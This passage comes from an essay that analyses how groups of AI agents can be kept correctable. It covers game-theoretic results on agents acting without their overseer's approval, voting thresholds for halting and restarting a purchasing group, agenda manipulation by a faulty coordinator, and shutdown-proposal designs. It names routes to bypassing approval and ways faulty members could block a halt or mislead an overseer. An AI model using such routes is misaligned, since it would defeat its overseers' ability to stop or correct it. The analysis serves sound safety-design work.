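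Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" for this reason. The term fits the theorem, which fails for some beliefs as soon as the constant is not zero, but it overstates how fragile any particular agent is. An agent with μ = 0.4 still waits for an acting partner if the saving is 0.1 or less, and an agent with μ = 0 tolerates a saving of up to 0.5. How much interaction a pair can tolerate depends on how far each agent is from its own limit. They also report group incorrigibility with several other ways of combining the two payoffs, including taking the maximum or the minimum, but leave those plots for a longer version of the paper. With the 40/60 split and some other beliefs, the game has no pure equilibrium, so it fails the first condition.

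### Robots that can ask for instructions

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) had already studied a different version in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, where two robots each choose between two actions or ask a human which one to take. This is a little closer to revising what an agent does, since the human redirects the robot instead of switching it off. The human picks the better action with probability p, so at p = 1/2 the human's choice is no better than chance. Their definition of a corrigible game is stricter than the one above because it requires both robots asking to be the only Nash equilibrium.

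The robots are unsure which of two games they are in. In one pair of games, each robot has a best action whatever the other does. This is like two industrial robots that don't know which of them should process which resource. As expected, the robots defer more to a more rational human in these games.

The second pair includes a *harmonic* game, which resembles rock-paper-scissors. Whatever the two robots do, one of them would rather switch, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Both robots still ask over a range of beliefs, but in some regions a robot asks more often as the human becomes less rational. If this held for real systems, an overseer could not take an increase in requests for approval as a sign of trust in their judgement.

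There is some reason to doubt this finding. When both robots ask a rational human, the model assigns each robot the best payoff it could get anywhere in the game. In the harmonic game that is 4 each, but the two payoffs add up to 5 in every outcome, so no decision by the human could give both robots 4. The model therefore overstates the value of joint supervision when the robots' interests conflict, which may partly explain the strange regions.

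Dable-Heath and colleagues also analyse a defender that can ask a human for help against an adversary, as in network security. The adversary doesn't know about the human, while the human sees the adversary's move before advising. The authors prove that the defender asks when two inequalities hold, one for each action it could take on its own. Three special cases follow:

- With a perfectly rational human (p = 1), any relevant uncertainty about the payoffs is enough to make the defender ask.
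- With a human who answers at random (p = 1/2), the defender never strictly prefers asking.
- With a human who always picks the worse option (p = 0), it never has a reason to ask.

Averaged over all symmetric games with two actions, a defender that is less certain which game it is playing tolerates a less rational human. With three actions, the defender appears to ask the human in a smaller range of cases, because it learns less from an imperfect human's answer. The results for a defender are less troubling than those for two robots, but they depend on stronger assumptions, namely that only one agent has to defer and that the human knows what the opponent has done.

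### How far the result reaches

These results assume idealised agents. Agrawal and colleagues' game has one overseer, and its main results, apart from the additive theorem, are for two agents. The agents choose once, at the same time, without communicating. They know each other's beliefs but do not change their own in response, although a real agent that learned of a colleague's pessimism might well reconsider. Waiting carries no penalty, whereas a real purchasing agent that waits may miss a discount. The human always knows the true payoffs.

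The failure also depends on human error. If the human always picked the best available option, an agent that waited would only add to the options, which can never lower the expected payoff, so waiting would be at least as good as anything else however payoffs are combined. In the advertising example, it is no longer an equilibrium for both agents to act once β falls below 0.625. At β = 0.4, the manager approves an action worth 1 about 92% of the time, and each agent would rather wait even if the other acts. Better decisions by the manager, or good reason for the agents to expect them, would therefore fix this case.

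Adding agents could create problems that checking each pair would miss. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden capability alone, may reach it together when that capability requires several others at once. A graph that records only links between pairs of capabilities does not show this. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together. These proofs concern what agents can do, not whether they defer, but the seven purchasing agents have the same problem. One may be able to accept a contract, another to approve the supplier and a third to pay, and only the three together can commit the firm's money.

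Language-model agents do not solve for equilibria, and the game does not estimate how often they would bypass an overseer. The closest experiments are about ethics. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks set in a consultancy and a software company. The teams did better on business goals but worse on ethical ones. Agents given a narrow part of a task dropped constraints that applied to the whole task, and aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that neither this study nor similar ones established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to start with. The experiments support the general claim that a team can behave worse than its members would alone. They do not show agents pre-empting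 each other, and direct tests are needed to find out whether members resist an order to stop.

The firm has planned for up to two faulty members in the purchasing group. In the game, every agent works as designed and all of them bypass the overseer at once. Whatever the exact numbers, a limit on the number of faulty members therefore gives no protection against this kind of failure.

### Taking away the option to act

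In the game, an agent can always act without approval, but a designer may be able to remove that option. If the bank releases a payment only after the head of purchasing has confirmed it, the payments agent can only ask for approval or do nothing.

Removing the "act" option for both agents in the advertising example solves the problem. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 then gets 0.39 by waiting and 0.01 by switching off. If agent 2 switches off, agent 1 gets 0.49 by waiting and 0 by switching off. Agent 2's payoffs are almost the same. Each agent does better by waiting whatever the other does, so the only remaining equilibrium is for both to wait.

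Removing the option for only one agent may not be enough. If only agent 1 loses it, both agents wait, because agent 2 expects 0.40 from waiting and 0.39 from acting. If only agent 2 loses it, agent 1 launches its campaign without approval, because it expects 0.41 from acting and 0.39 from waiting. A designer without the table could hardly guess which agent to restrict, so restricting both is safer.

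This is the most reliable remedy available because it does not depend on what the agents believe, but the designer must find every way of acting without approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define "act" to cover any means of preventing the human from switching the agent off. For the payments agent, that would include a payment scheduled before the request, a second login, or a subagent with its own access to the bank. The designer can look for these with the audit of routes from the overseer to each effect.

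Removing the bypass still leaves several problems. An agent that is pessimistic about its task may switch itself off instead of asking. This is harmless in most halts, but not if the agent still has to cancel open orders. An agent that does ask still chooses what to tell the overseer, and a misleading request can get a bad purchase approved. The overseer also has more requests to answer, and a tired or hurried overseer will probably make more mistakes.

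### When members must be able to act alone

Some members need to act without asking, for instance when a price is valid for only a few seconds. For these cases, Agrawal and colleagues suggest several approaches, which they have not tested. Their payoff table roughly indicates how well each would work.

The designer could make payoffs closer to additive by giving the two campaigns separate budgets, provided the campaigns did not also compete for customers. In the purchasing group, the firm could give the negotiator and the ordering agent separate budgets and separate suppliers. The firm would then lose volume discounts and the freedom to move money to the better purchase, and these advantages may be why it wanted a group.

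Another suggestion is to reward agents so that each takes account of its effect on the others. This would achieve little in the advertising example, because both agents are already rewarded according to the whole firm's profit. They disagree about which campaign will make money, and dividing the reward differently would not resolve that. The approach makes more sense where agents have separate rewards, as when a negotiator is trained on the discounts it obtains.

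Rewarding agents directly for waiting works better in theory. A bonus of 0.1 for any agent that waits would make waiting the best choice for both agents in every row and column of the table. But the right size depends on the agents' beliefs, which the designer of a language-model agent cannot directly observe. A bonus that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large makes agents ask about everything.

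Communication helps only in some games. The two cyber-defence systems could agree to wait, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement, since 6 is more than 4. The advertising agents could make the same agreement, but agent 2 knows that agent 1 would gain 0.02 by breaking it.

Letting the agents move in turn can help too, if the later agent sees what the earlier one has done. Suppose agent 1 goes first and cannot take its choice back. If it waits, agent 2 will wait, and agent 1 expects 0.39. If it acts, agent 2 will act, and agent 1 expects −0.10. So it waits, and the manager decides about both campaigns. If agent 2 goes first instead and waits, agent 1 will act, which leaves agent 2 with 0.03. So agent 2 acts for 0.10, and agent 1 follows. Whether these two agents are correctable therefore depends on which one moves first. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend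 on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that order also matters in practice, with large swings in the results of language-model groups when only the order of the agents' roles changed.

Any of these arrangements may stop working as the agents learn. Dable-Heath and colleagues expect that robots that keep updating their beliefs about the human's preferences will become certain of them and then stop asking a human who sometimes errs. The formula for one agent gives a similar result. If experience reduces σ from 1 to 0.5, the limit on μ falls from 0.5 to 0.125, so an agent with μ = 0.4 that used to ask will now act. A purchasing group that deferred to its overseer in the first month may no longer do so after a year of routine orders, even if nobody has changed its instructions.

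## How many members it should take to halt, revise or restart the group

An overseer who can stop every member directly does not need the members' agreement. The firm may still want the members to have their own way to stop the group, because they work through the night and will often notice problems first. It then has to choose a threshold k, the number of the n members who must agree. The best threshold for a halt is too low for a revision or a restart.

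### Whether members should vote at all

Under the simplest rule, the members have no vote, and only the overseer can halt the group or change its objective. No member then has a veto, as long as the overseer's order reaches each member without passing through another. This rule is enough for a group whose mistakes can safely be left until morning. It may not be enough for the purchasing agents, which could pay forty invoices from a fake supplier before the head of purchasing wakes up.

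Members should be able to halt the group by vote, but their votes should never limit the overseer's power to halt it. The group halts if the overseer orders it *or* if k members vote for it. If halting required both, members could block the overseer's order by abstaining.

Votes on revisions are harder to justify, because members could use them to choose an objective that nobody outside the group wanted. The overseer should normally choose the objective, but votes still matter in two situations. The firm may let the group make small revisions by itself, such as tightening a delivery target. Members may also have to agree on which of the overseer's orders is current, for example after a faulty coordinator has given one order to three members and a different order to three others.

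### The range for a halt

Suppose that k votes halt the group and that up to f members are faulty. The faulty members can force a halt by themselves if there are at least k of them, so k has to be at least f + 1. They can block a halt by withholding their votes if the other n − f members are too few, so k can be at most n − f. Together these give

f + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − f.

If k is in this range, the faulty members can neither force a halt nor block one that all the working members want. For seven agents with up to two faulty, k can be 3, 4 or 5.

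A suitable k exists only if n is at least 2f + 1. The smallest group in which no single member has a veto therefore has three members and requires two votes. In a pair, either agent can force a halt if k = 1, and either can block one if k = 2.

Cryptographers use the same condition. In a threshold signature scheme, each member holds a share of a signing key, and any k members can together produce a signature that fewer than k cannot. *Practical Threshold Signatures* (Shoup, 2000) requires k ≥ t + 1 and l − t ≥ k, where l is the number of members and t is the number who are corrupt. A stop switch could check one such signature instead of counting votes. The signature also proves that at least k − t uncorrupted members agreed. If two members are corrupt, at least one uncorrupted member must have agreed when k = 3, and at least three when k = 5.

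The range holds only if k is a fixed number. Under a rule such as "a majority of those who reply", two faulty members could outvote the only working member that answered in time. Subagents also must not vote, because the supplier searcher and its five subagents would then have six votes between them.

The firm must also recheck the range of workable thresholds whenever a member leaves. If two working members leave and two of the remaining five may still be faulty, only k = 3 works. With four members and two possibly faulty, no threshold works.

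Giving some members more votes narrows the range of workable thresholds. The f members with the most votes might all be faulty, so the threshold has to exceed their combined votes, and the other members must have enough votes to reach it. If the compliance checker has two votes and the other six members have one each, the threshold can be 4 or 5 out of 8. If the checker has three votes, only 5 out of 9 works, and if it has four, no threshold works.

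### Two out of three in industrial plants

Engineers long ago solved the smallest case, a group of three. A chemical plant may have three sensors measuring the pressure in a vessel and a safety system that shuts the process down when any two read too high. One broken sensor can then neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

Requiring two out of three sensors to agree helps even when none is broken. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of dangerous pressures, raises a false alarm 1% of the time, and errs independently of the others. Two sensors that can each trigger a shutdown miss only 1% of dangers but double the false alarms to 2%. If both have to agree, false alarms fall to 0.01% but misses rise to 19%. A system that needs two out of three to agree misses 2.8% and gives false alarms 0.03% of the time, both lower than for a single sensor.

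The comparison with AI agents has limits. Engineers can test a pressure sensor against a known pressure, but they have no such reference for an agent's judgment of whether a supplier is fraudulent. An attacker can also try to persuade the agent. Plants keep the safety system separate from the equipment that runs the process, whereas the purchasing agents would be voting on whether to stop their own work.

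### Error rates for seven agents

Give the seven agents the same accuracy and let them check for danger at the same moments. The number that detect a real danger then follows a binomial distribution, and with a threshold of k the group misses the danger with probability

P(miss) = Σ (7 choose j) × 0.9^j × 0.1^(7−j), summed over j from 0 to k − 1.

The false alarm rate is the corresponding sum from k to 7, with 0.01 and 0.99 in place of 0.9 and 0.1. The last two columns of the table show what happens when two members are faulty in the most harmful way.

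| Votes needed | Missed danger, all working | False halt, all working | Missed danger, two never vote to halt | False halt, two always vote to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001% | 6.8% | 0.001% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.018% | 0.0034% | 0.86% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.00003% | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.0000002% | 41% | 0.001% |

With hourly checks, a threshold of one member would halt a healthy group about 595 times a year, while a threshold of three would halt it about once every three and a half years.

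A threshold of five is within the permitted range, but with two faulty members the group fails to halt for 41% of dangers. The inequality guarantees only that the working members can halt the group if they all agree. At k = 5, all five working members must notice the danger, which happens with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. At k = 3, the group still halts if two of them miss it.

The firm can choose between the thresholds by calculating how strong the evidence is when exactly k members vote to halt. Each vote to halt multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9/0.01 = 90, and each vote to carry on multiplies them by 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1. Three votes to halt and four to carry on therefore raise the odds by a factor of 76, while two to halt and five to carry on lower them to less than a tenth of their previous value.

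If one check in a thousand involves real danger, the chance of danger after three votes to halt is about 7%. Halting is worthwhile at that point if missing a danger is more than about 13 times as bad as halting needlessly. With only two votes, it would have to be about 12,000 times as bad. Three is therefore the best threshold for any ratio between those figures, which helps because the firm is unlikely to know the ratio exactly.

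The threshold of three is set below a majority because these agents miss real danger far more often than they see danger that isn't there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a simple majority would be the most reliable rule if members were independent, danger and safety were equally likely, and members were equally accurate in both situations, which these agents are not.

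A badly chosen threshold can also give members a reason not to vote according to their own evidence. The encyclopedia describes this problem among human voters who all want the correct decision. A vote matters only when it is decisive, so a careful voter asks what would have to be true for their vote to be decisive.

At k = 1, an agent's vote to halt is decisive only if the other six all saw nothing, in which case the combined evidence is about 10,000 to one against danger. An agent that reasons this way won't report what it saw. At k = 5, an agent's vote is decisive only if four others have voted to halt, so it should vote to halt even if it saw nothing. At k = 3, with the costs above, an agent does best to report what it sees.

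### When all seven run the same model

All these figures assume the agents err independently. They probably do not, since a firm may well run all seven on the same language model, and an invoice that deceives one copy is likely to deceive the others.

Safety engineers allow for this with a *beta factor*, the share of failures that affect all the sensors at once. A similar model for the agents supposes that on a fraction c of occasions all seven give the same answer, with the accuracy of a single agent, and that they err independently the rest of the time. Then

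P(miss) = c × 0.1 + (1 − c) × P(miss if independent).

The table compares independent agents with agents that share an answer on 20% of occasions. The 20% is only an illustration.

| Votes needed | Missed danger, independent | Missed danger, c = 20% | False halt, independent | False halt, c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001% | 2.0% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 0.018% | 2.0% | 0.0034% | 0.20% |
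| 5 | 2.6% | 4.1% | 0.0000002% | 0.20% |

At k = 3, the group now misses over a hundred times as many dangers, and hourly checks produce about 18 needless halts a year. Adding agents would not help, because the miss rate cannot fall below c × 0.1. If the agents always gave the same answer, the group would perform like a single agent at every threshold, missing 10% of dangers and raising false alarms 1% of the time.

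Even a small overlap, with c at 1%, raises the miss rate for k = 3 to 0.12%, nearly seven times the rate for independent agents. The firm can estimate c by giving all seven agents the same test cases. Seven independent agents would all miss the same danger about once in ten million cases, so if all seven miss one even once in a thousand cases, they are not independent.

Members' votes can also become correlated when members copy each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, voters who mimic a few opinion leaders are no more reliable together than a small number of independent voters. Members should therefore vote before seeing anyone else's vote, especially the coordinator's.

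Shared models affect the limit on faulty members too. If four of the seven agents run one model and that model has a flaw, four members are faulty at once, and no threshold designed to tolerate two will work. To survive the failure of any one model, the firm could run at most two members on each, which takes at least four models. Even then, a flaw in a model that runs two members leaves no room for another faulty member. Different models may also fail together, because developers train them on much of the same text.

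### Why a revision needs five of seven

Three votes are enough for a halt partly because it does not matter which three members cast them. If members 1, 2 and 3 vote to halt and members 4, 5 and 6 separately do the same, the group halts. But if the first three adopt one new objective and the other three adopt another, the group splits.

Any two coalitions of k members have at least 2k − n members in common. A working member votes for only one new objective at a time, whereas a faulty member may vote for both and tell each side what it wants to hear. To rule out two conflicting decisions, the overlap has to include at least one working member, so

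2k − n ≥ f + 1.

For seven members, two of them faulty, this means 2k ≥ 10, so k must be at least 5. It also can't be more than 5, or the two faulty members could block every revision. Five is therefore the only threshold that works for this group. With two faulty members, no smaller group has a workable threshold, because the two conditions together require n ≥ 3f + 1. Shoup mentions the same choice, k = l − t with t below l/3, for protocols that let computers agree when some of them are corrupt.

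One faulty member is enough to make a simple majority fail. Suppose three agents want to require security certificates, three want to require local suppliers, and the coordinator is faulty. The coordinator tells the first three that it votes for certificates and tells the other three that it votes for local suppliers. Each side counts four votes out of seven and starts buying under its own rule.

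If a group of seven needs five votes to revise its objective and its two faulty members refuse to vote, all five working members must agree, so one that honestly disagrees can stop the revision. In a larger group of ten, with two faulty members, the threshold can be seven or eight. At seven, the eight working members can still revise the objective when one of them dissents. For a group of seven, the overseer's power to revise the objective without a vote is the better safeguard.

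### Choosing among several objectives

With only two options, majority rule has a special status. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- *Anonymity*: it does not matter who casts which vote.
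- *Neutrality*: if every voter switches sides, so does the result.
- *Positive responsiveness*: extra votes for an option never count against it, and they break a tie in its favour.

The purchasing group's thresholds are deliberately not neutral. A halt needs three votes and carrying on needs five, which creates a presumption in favour of stopping. A revision needs five votes, while keeping the present objective needs only three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that such a bias can be justified, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. May's theorem is therefore a reason to prefer four of seven only if the firm considers both errors equally bad.

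More options bring a different problem. Suppose the agents may choose among four objectives: the lowest price (A), certified suppliers only (B), the fastest delivery (C) and local suppliers only (D). The agents rank these objectives as follows.

| Members | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 and 4 | C | D | A | B |
| 5 and 6 | D | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | B | C | D |

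Six of the seven members prefer D to A. Five prefer C to D, five prefer B to C, and five prefer A to B. The group can therefore vote to move from A to D, then to C, then to B, and then back to A, with at least five votes each time. No member is faulty, and each has a consistent ranking.

Whoever decides what the group votes on can exploit this cycle. A coordinator that wants B can propose D, then C, then B, and then stop. The group started with A and ends up with B, although five of its seven members prefer A. The coordinator has only one vote but has effectively forced a revision, so an auditor looking for forcing vetoes should check who sets the agenda.

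By Nakamura's theorem, cycles become possible once the number of options reaches the voting rule's *Nakamura number*, which is the smallest number of deciding coalitions that have no member common to all of them. The theorem guarantees an option that no coalition can vote to replace, whatever the members' rankings, if and only if there are fewer options than this number (Kumabe and Mihara, 2008, *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games*).

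Freixas and Kurz (2017) report in *Bounds for the Nakamura number* that, for a threshold of k out of n, the Nakamura number is n/(n − k), rounded up. Each deciding coalition leaves out at most n − k members, and every member must be left out of at least one coalition. With a threshold of five out of seven, each coalition leaves out at most two members, so it takes four coalitions. In the example, the vote for A over B leaves out members 1 and 2, B over C leaves out 3 and 4, C over D leaves out 5 and 6, and D over A leaves out 7.

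| Votes needed, out of 7 | Nakamura number | Most options with a stable choice guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 | infinite | any finite number |

Raising the threshold prevents cycles but makes revisions easier to block. If six of seven members must agree, two faulty members can block any revision, and if all seven must agree, a single member can. Freixas and Kurz show that the Nakamura number is infinite only if some member has a veto.

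More elaborate rules do not avoid the conflict. In *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, Blair and Pollak (1982) studied rules that never produce cycles and that satisfy the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions: the rule must handle every combination of rankings, compare two options without regard to a third, and follow unanimous preferences. Under any such rule, if there are more options than members, some member can veto the choice between at least some pairs of options. As the number of options grows without limit, the share of pairs that some member can veto approaches 100%.

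The firm's best remedy is to limit the options. The overseer puts forward one proposal, the members vote on it against the present objective, and the result stands for a fixed period. Without the fixed period, the members could repeat the cycle above, which consists entirely of votes on one proposal at a time. Alternatively, the overseer can shortlist at most three objectives, including the present one.

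A stable choice is also easier to guarantee if the options differ in only a few respects. Suppose the objectives are different weightings of price, delivery time and other goals, and each member's preferences are convex, meaning roughly that it ranks a compromise between two weightings at least as high as the worse of the two. The economist Joseph Greenberg showed that, under some technical assumptions, a stable choice then exists if k/n is greater than d/(d + 1), where d is the number of weights that can vary independently. Five of seven meets this condition for two such weights but not for three.

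A stable choice may be to keep the present objective. Kumabe and Mihara show that if a finite group has no member with a veto and its Nakamura number is above three, there must be some ways to split the members so that neither side can decide. For example, if five of seven members must agree, a four-to-three split leaves the objective as it is. Members that only need to carry out the overseer's revision can avoid the whole problem, because they confirm a single order rather than rank alternatives.

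Cycles may also be uncommon in practice. Nakamura's theorem shows only that some set of rankings produces a cycle, and a particular group may not have those rankings. Seven copies of one model will probably rank objectives alike. This similarity makes cycles less likely, but it also makes the copies' errors more dangerous.

### The case for letting one member stop the group

Some successful organisations give every member a way to stop the work. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who sees a defect can pull a cord. The cord calls a team leader, and the line usually keeps moving until it reaches a fixed point shortly afterwards, where it stops unless the leader has dealt with the problem.

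A one-vote halt can make sense when only one member is in a position to see the danger. A worker on an assembly line may be the only person who can see a loose bolt. In the purchasing group, only the payments agent may see that a supplier's bank account has changed. The other agents' silence is then no evidence against danger, and under a three-vote rule the only agent that knows about the change could not halt the group alone. The figures above assume instead that all seven agents can see the danger equally well. On that assumption, if one agent raises the alarm and six see nothing, a halt is worthwhile only if a missed danger does about ten million times as much harm as a needless halt.

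Some designs for keeping a single AI correctable also use vetoes. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* divides an AI into two components, which it calls subagents, though neither is an agent that a member has started. At each step, the two components must agree on what the AI does, or it takes a default action chosen in advance. One component pursues the AI's ordinary task and plans as though the shutdown button will certainly stay unpressed, while the other pursues shutdown and plans as though the button will certainly be pressed.

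Neither component plans as though it could influence the button, so in theory neither has a reason to tamper with it. The task component expects the button to stay unpressed and the shutdown component expects it to be pressed, so they agree that each will control the AI in the case it expects. Until the outcome is known, either can veto an action that it expects to be worse than the default. The shutdown component would, for example, veto building an agent that ignored the button, which Soares and colleagues found that their own design did not prevent. These vetoes apply to the AI's actions but cannot block the halt, because the task component has already agreed to give up control if someone presses the button.

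Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the default action is hard to choose. It should be harmless, but if the default is to do nothing, the shutdown component may prefer that to any other action and veto all work. They also leave aside how to specify the two goals and how to stop one component from disabling the other.

Commenters on the proposal raised further objections:

- A component could demand a larger share of the benefits by threatening to veto everything.
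- With many components, some veto becomes almost certain. If a hundred components each vetoed 1% of actions independently, 63% of actions would fail. One answer was that components which differ only slightly would veto the same actions, so their vetoes would not be independent.
- Both components act on false beliefs about the button, so the AI may accept bad bets about whether someone will press it. Wentworth and Lorell's design depends on those beliefs, and a reply in the discussion accepted that this was a drawback.
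- Neither component protects the button. The shutdown component would not veto its removal, because it plans as though the press will come anyway.

The proposal is still a sketch for idealised reasoners in a setting with two time steps, but it suggests a useful distinction for the purchasing group between approving a contract and stopping the group. The firm could reasonably require the negotiator, the compliance checker and the payments agent all to approve any contract above £50,000. Each could then veto such a contract, and a wrong refusal would lose the firm one deal, but none of them could veto a decision to stop the group.

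### A pause that lapses

A compromise is to let any member pause the group for a short time. The pause becomes a halt if two other members or the overseer confirm it, and otherwise it lapses. The payments agent can then pause the group for, say, fifteen minutes while it shows the others the changed bank account. If two of them agree, that makes the three votes a halt needs anyway.

A faulty member can still force a pause, so the firm has to limit how much time such a member can waste. If each member may pause the group once a day for fifteen minutes, two faulty members can stop it for at most half an hour, or about 2% of the day. With independent errors and hourly checks, some member would also raise a false alarm by honest mistake about 1.6 times a day, stopping the group for roughly 25 minutes in total.

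A pause can still do damage despite the time limit, because a hostile member could save it for the 15 minutes in which a supplier's offer expires. The firm can reduce this risk by letting a member pause only the kind of action it objects to, so that an alarm about a bank account stops payments but not bidding.

If a pause lapses unless confirmed, the group will go back to work during a real emergency if the other members are down and the overseer is asleep. Keeping the pause in place until someone lifts it would prevent this, but it would give every member a forcing veto for as long as the overseer was away.

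A better rule is that the pause lapses only after at least five members have answered the alarm. If at most two members are faulty, the other five can always answer, so the faulty ones cannot prolong the pause by staying silent. If fewer than five answer, more members have failed than the design allows for, and the group should stay paused until the overseer has looked at it.

The members that answer also need to see the evidence. If only the payments agent has access to the bank, the others can only guess whether to believe it. They will probably let the pause lapse, leaving the danger unaddressed. Giving two other members read-only access to the bank statement would help more than a longer pause.

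### Restarting after a halt

It should generally be harder to restart the group than to halt it. A needless halt delays some of the firm's deliveries, while a wrong restart puts the group back into whatever danger led to the halt.

Suppose a group has seven members, and three votes halt it and four restart it. Three members who see danger can halt the group, the other four can restart it, and the first three can halt it again. Freixas and Kurz describe a similar endless alternation in committees where two opposing groups can each change the status quo. If a restart needs five votes, at least one member who voted to halt must also vote to restart, because three and five add up to more than seven.

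One faulty member is enough to bring the alternation back. If two working members want a halt and four want to restart, the seventh can vote to halt, then to restart, and so on, turning the group on and off as it pleases. To prevent this, every halting coalition and every restarting coalition must share a working member. With h votes for a halt and r for a restart, the condition is

h + r − n ≥ f + 1.

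If three votes could halt the group, a restart would have to take all seven, which would give every member a veto over restarting. If a halt took four votes, a restart would have to take six, and two faulty members could block it. Only five votes for each works with seven members, and five is a poor threshold for a halt. If the members decide everything themselves, they cannot have both an easy halt and a safe restart. The firm should therefore keep the three-vote halt and require the overseer's approval for a restart.

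Repeated voting is another reason to involve the overseer. Suppose the danger is still present and the agents err independently at each vote. If a restart takes four votes, the group will restart by mistake in about 0.27% of votes, but with hourly votes the chance of a mistaken restart within a day is 6.3%. Requiring five votes lowers that daily chance to 0.42%. If the agents share a blind spot, asking them again adds little information, and they may restart the group on the first vote.

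The overseer can still use the members' votes as advice. Five votes to restart could count as a request, which the head of purchasing grants after checking the cause of the halt with a source outside the group, such as the bank. An unconfirmed pause, however, ends without the overseer's approval, because only one member has raised an alarm and the others have had a chance to examine it.

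## Who outside the group may order a halt

So far the group has had one overseer, the head of purchasing, who can halt it at any time and must approve a restart. But the head of purchasing takes holidays, some of the agents may belong to other companies, and a government may order the developer of the agents' model to withdraw it. The firm therefore has to decide whose orders the agents should obey.

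### One overseer or several

With a single overseer, the members never get conflicting orders from different people. But the overseer has both kinds of veto over the group. While the overseer is asleep, nobody outside the group can halt it, and an attacker who steals the overseer's password can halt or redirect it.

Suppose the firm instead names the heads of purchasing, finance and security as overseers, and allows for one of them being absent or mistaken. The rule for choosing a threshold applies to people as well as agents, so two of the three must agree if none is to have a veto. That works for revisions and restarts but may be too slow for a halt, since an overseer who is the only one awake would have to wake another first. The firm can let any overseer halt the group alone, because a needless halt usually only delays deliveries. A second halt on the same grounds should require two signatures,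 since one overseer could otherwise keep halting the group each time the other two restarted it.

These arrangements work only if the members can check who sent an order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of the power to stop dangerous machines, describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent this obedient gives a forcing veto to anyone who can imitate its overseer.

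### Escalators, process plants, railways and agents

The law has long had to decide who may stop a running machine. Perez distinguishes four kinds of interruption, each with a typical technology.

| Technology | How it stops | Who may order it | What evidence justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | At once, and usually safely | Anyone present | A danger that anyone can see |
| Process plant | In a set sequence, because an abrupt stop can cause a toxic release | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Readings beyond limits that technical standards set |
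| Railway | By coordination with the other trains on the line | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Signals that the rulebooks define |
| Agentic AI | Only partly at any one place | The developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement |

Giving everyone the authority to stop a machine doesn't ensure that anyone will. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. If three overseers can each halt the purchasing group, each may likewise assume that another is handling the problem, so the firm should put one of them on duty each night.

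A refinery worker may see a danger without knowing how to shut the plant down safely. Since 2017, California has required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. The purchasing group could divide authority the same way for dangers that only one member can see. The payments agent would report the changed bank account, and the overseer on duty would decide whether to order a halt.

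A purchasing agent that has received a halt order should stay stopped until it is told to resume. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules set a similar requirement for train drivers. Staff warned of an obstruction by clipping small explosive charges to the rail, and a driver who set one off had to stop. If no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

Perez also sets out six ways a stop can fail, partly from documented incidents and partly from imagined ones:

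- An agent sells off an investment portfolio before its owner can react.
- An agent lets an oven overheat, and the only person at home is a child with no account.
- An agent diverts power from a country's desalination plants, which stay down for days after someone halts the agent.
- A system gets round a safeguard, causes a catastrophe and resists the halt, while the evidence for halting it is hard to find.
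- An assistant drifts away from its task in small steps, none of which would justify a stop.
- The person in charge has a way to stop and a duty to use it, but carries on. Pilots break off only about 3% of the unstable landing approaches that they should abandon.

Appointing more overseers would help in the kitchen case and perhaps in the cockpit case. It would help little in the portfolio case, where the harm is done before any person can respond, and it would not restore the water supply.

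### Members with different owners

Suppose the buying firm owns only the coordinator, the intake agent and the payments agent. A software company owns the supplier searcher and the negotiator, and a logistics company owns the compliance checker and the ordering agent. Each company runs its agents on its own servers and can stop only those agents.

A halt has to stop every member, so all three companies must cooperate. Each owner can therefore veto a halt, although nobody agreed to a unanimity rule. An owner can also withdraw its agents at any time, which forces a halt if the others cannot work without them. The result may be worse if the others keep running. For example, the logistics company could withdraw the compliance checker and leave the ordering agent running.

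Letting the members vote does not remove these vetoes. If each owner decides how its agents vote, the buying firm's three votes are enough to halt the group. The firm can also block any revision, because a revision needs five votes and the other two companies have only four between them. To prevent this, no owner may have more than two of the seven members, so there must be at least four owners. Even then, a company that ignores the result can keep running any agent on its servers.

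A single agent can have the same problem. The companies that built, use and host its model can each stop part of the agent's activity, but Perez finds that none of them can stop all of it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of who may order a shutdown of ordinary business software, where the vendor or the customer's chief information officer might claim that right.

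### Contracts, hosts and emergency powers

The easiest remedy is a contract in which each owner agrees to stop its agents within, say, one minute of an order from any overseer it names. The contract can also settle who pays for a needless halt and who may lift one. The owners then consent when they sign rather than during an emergency.

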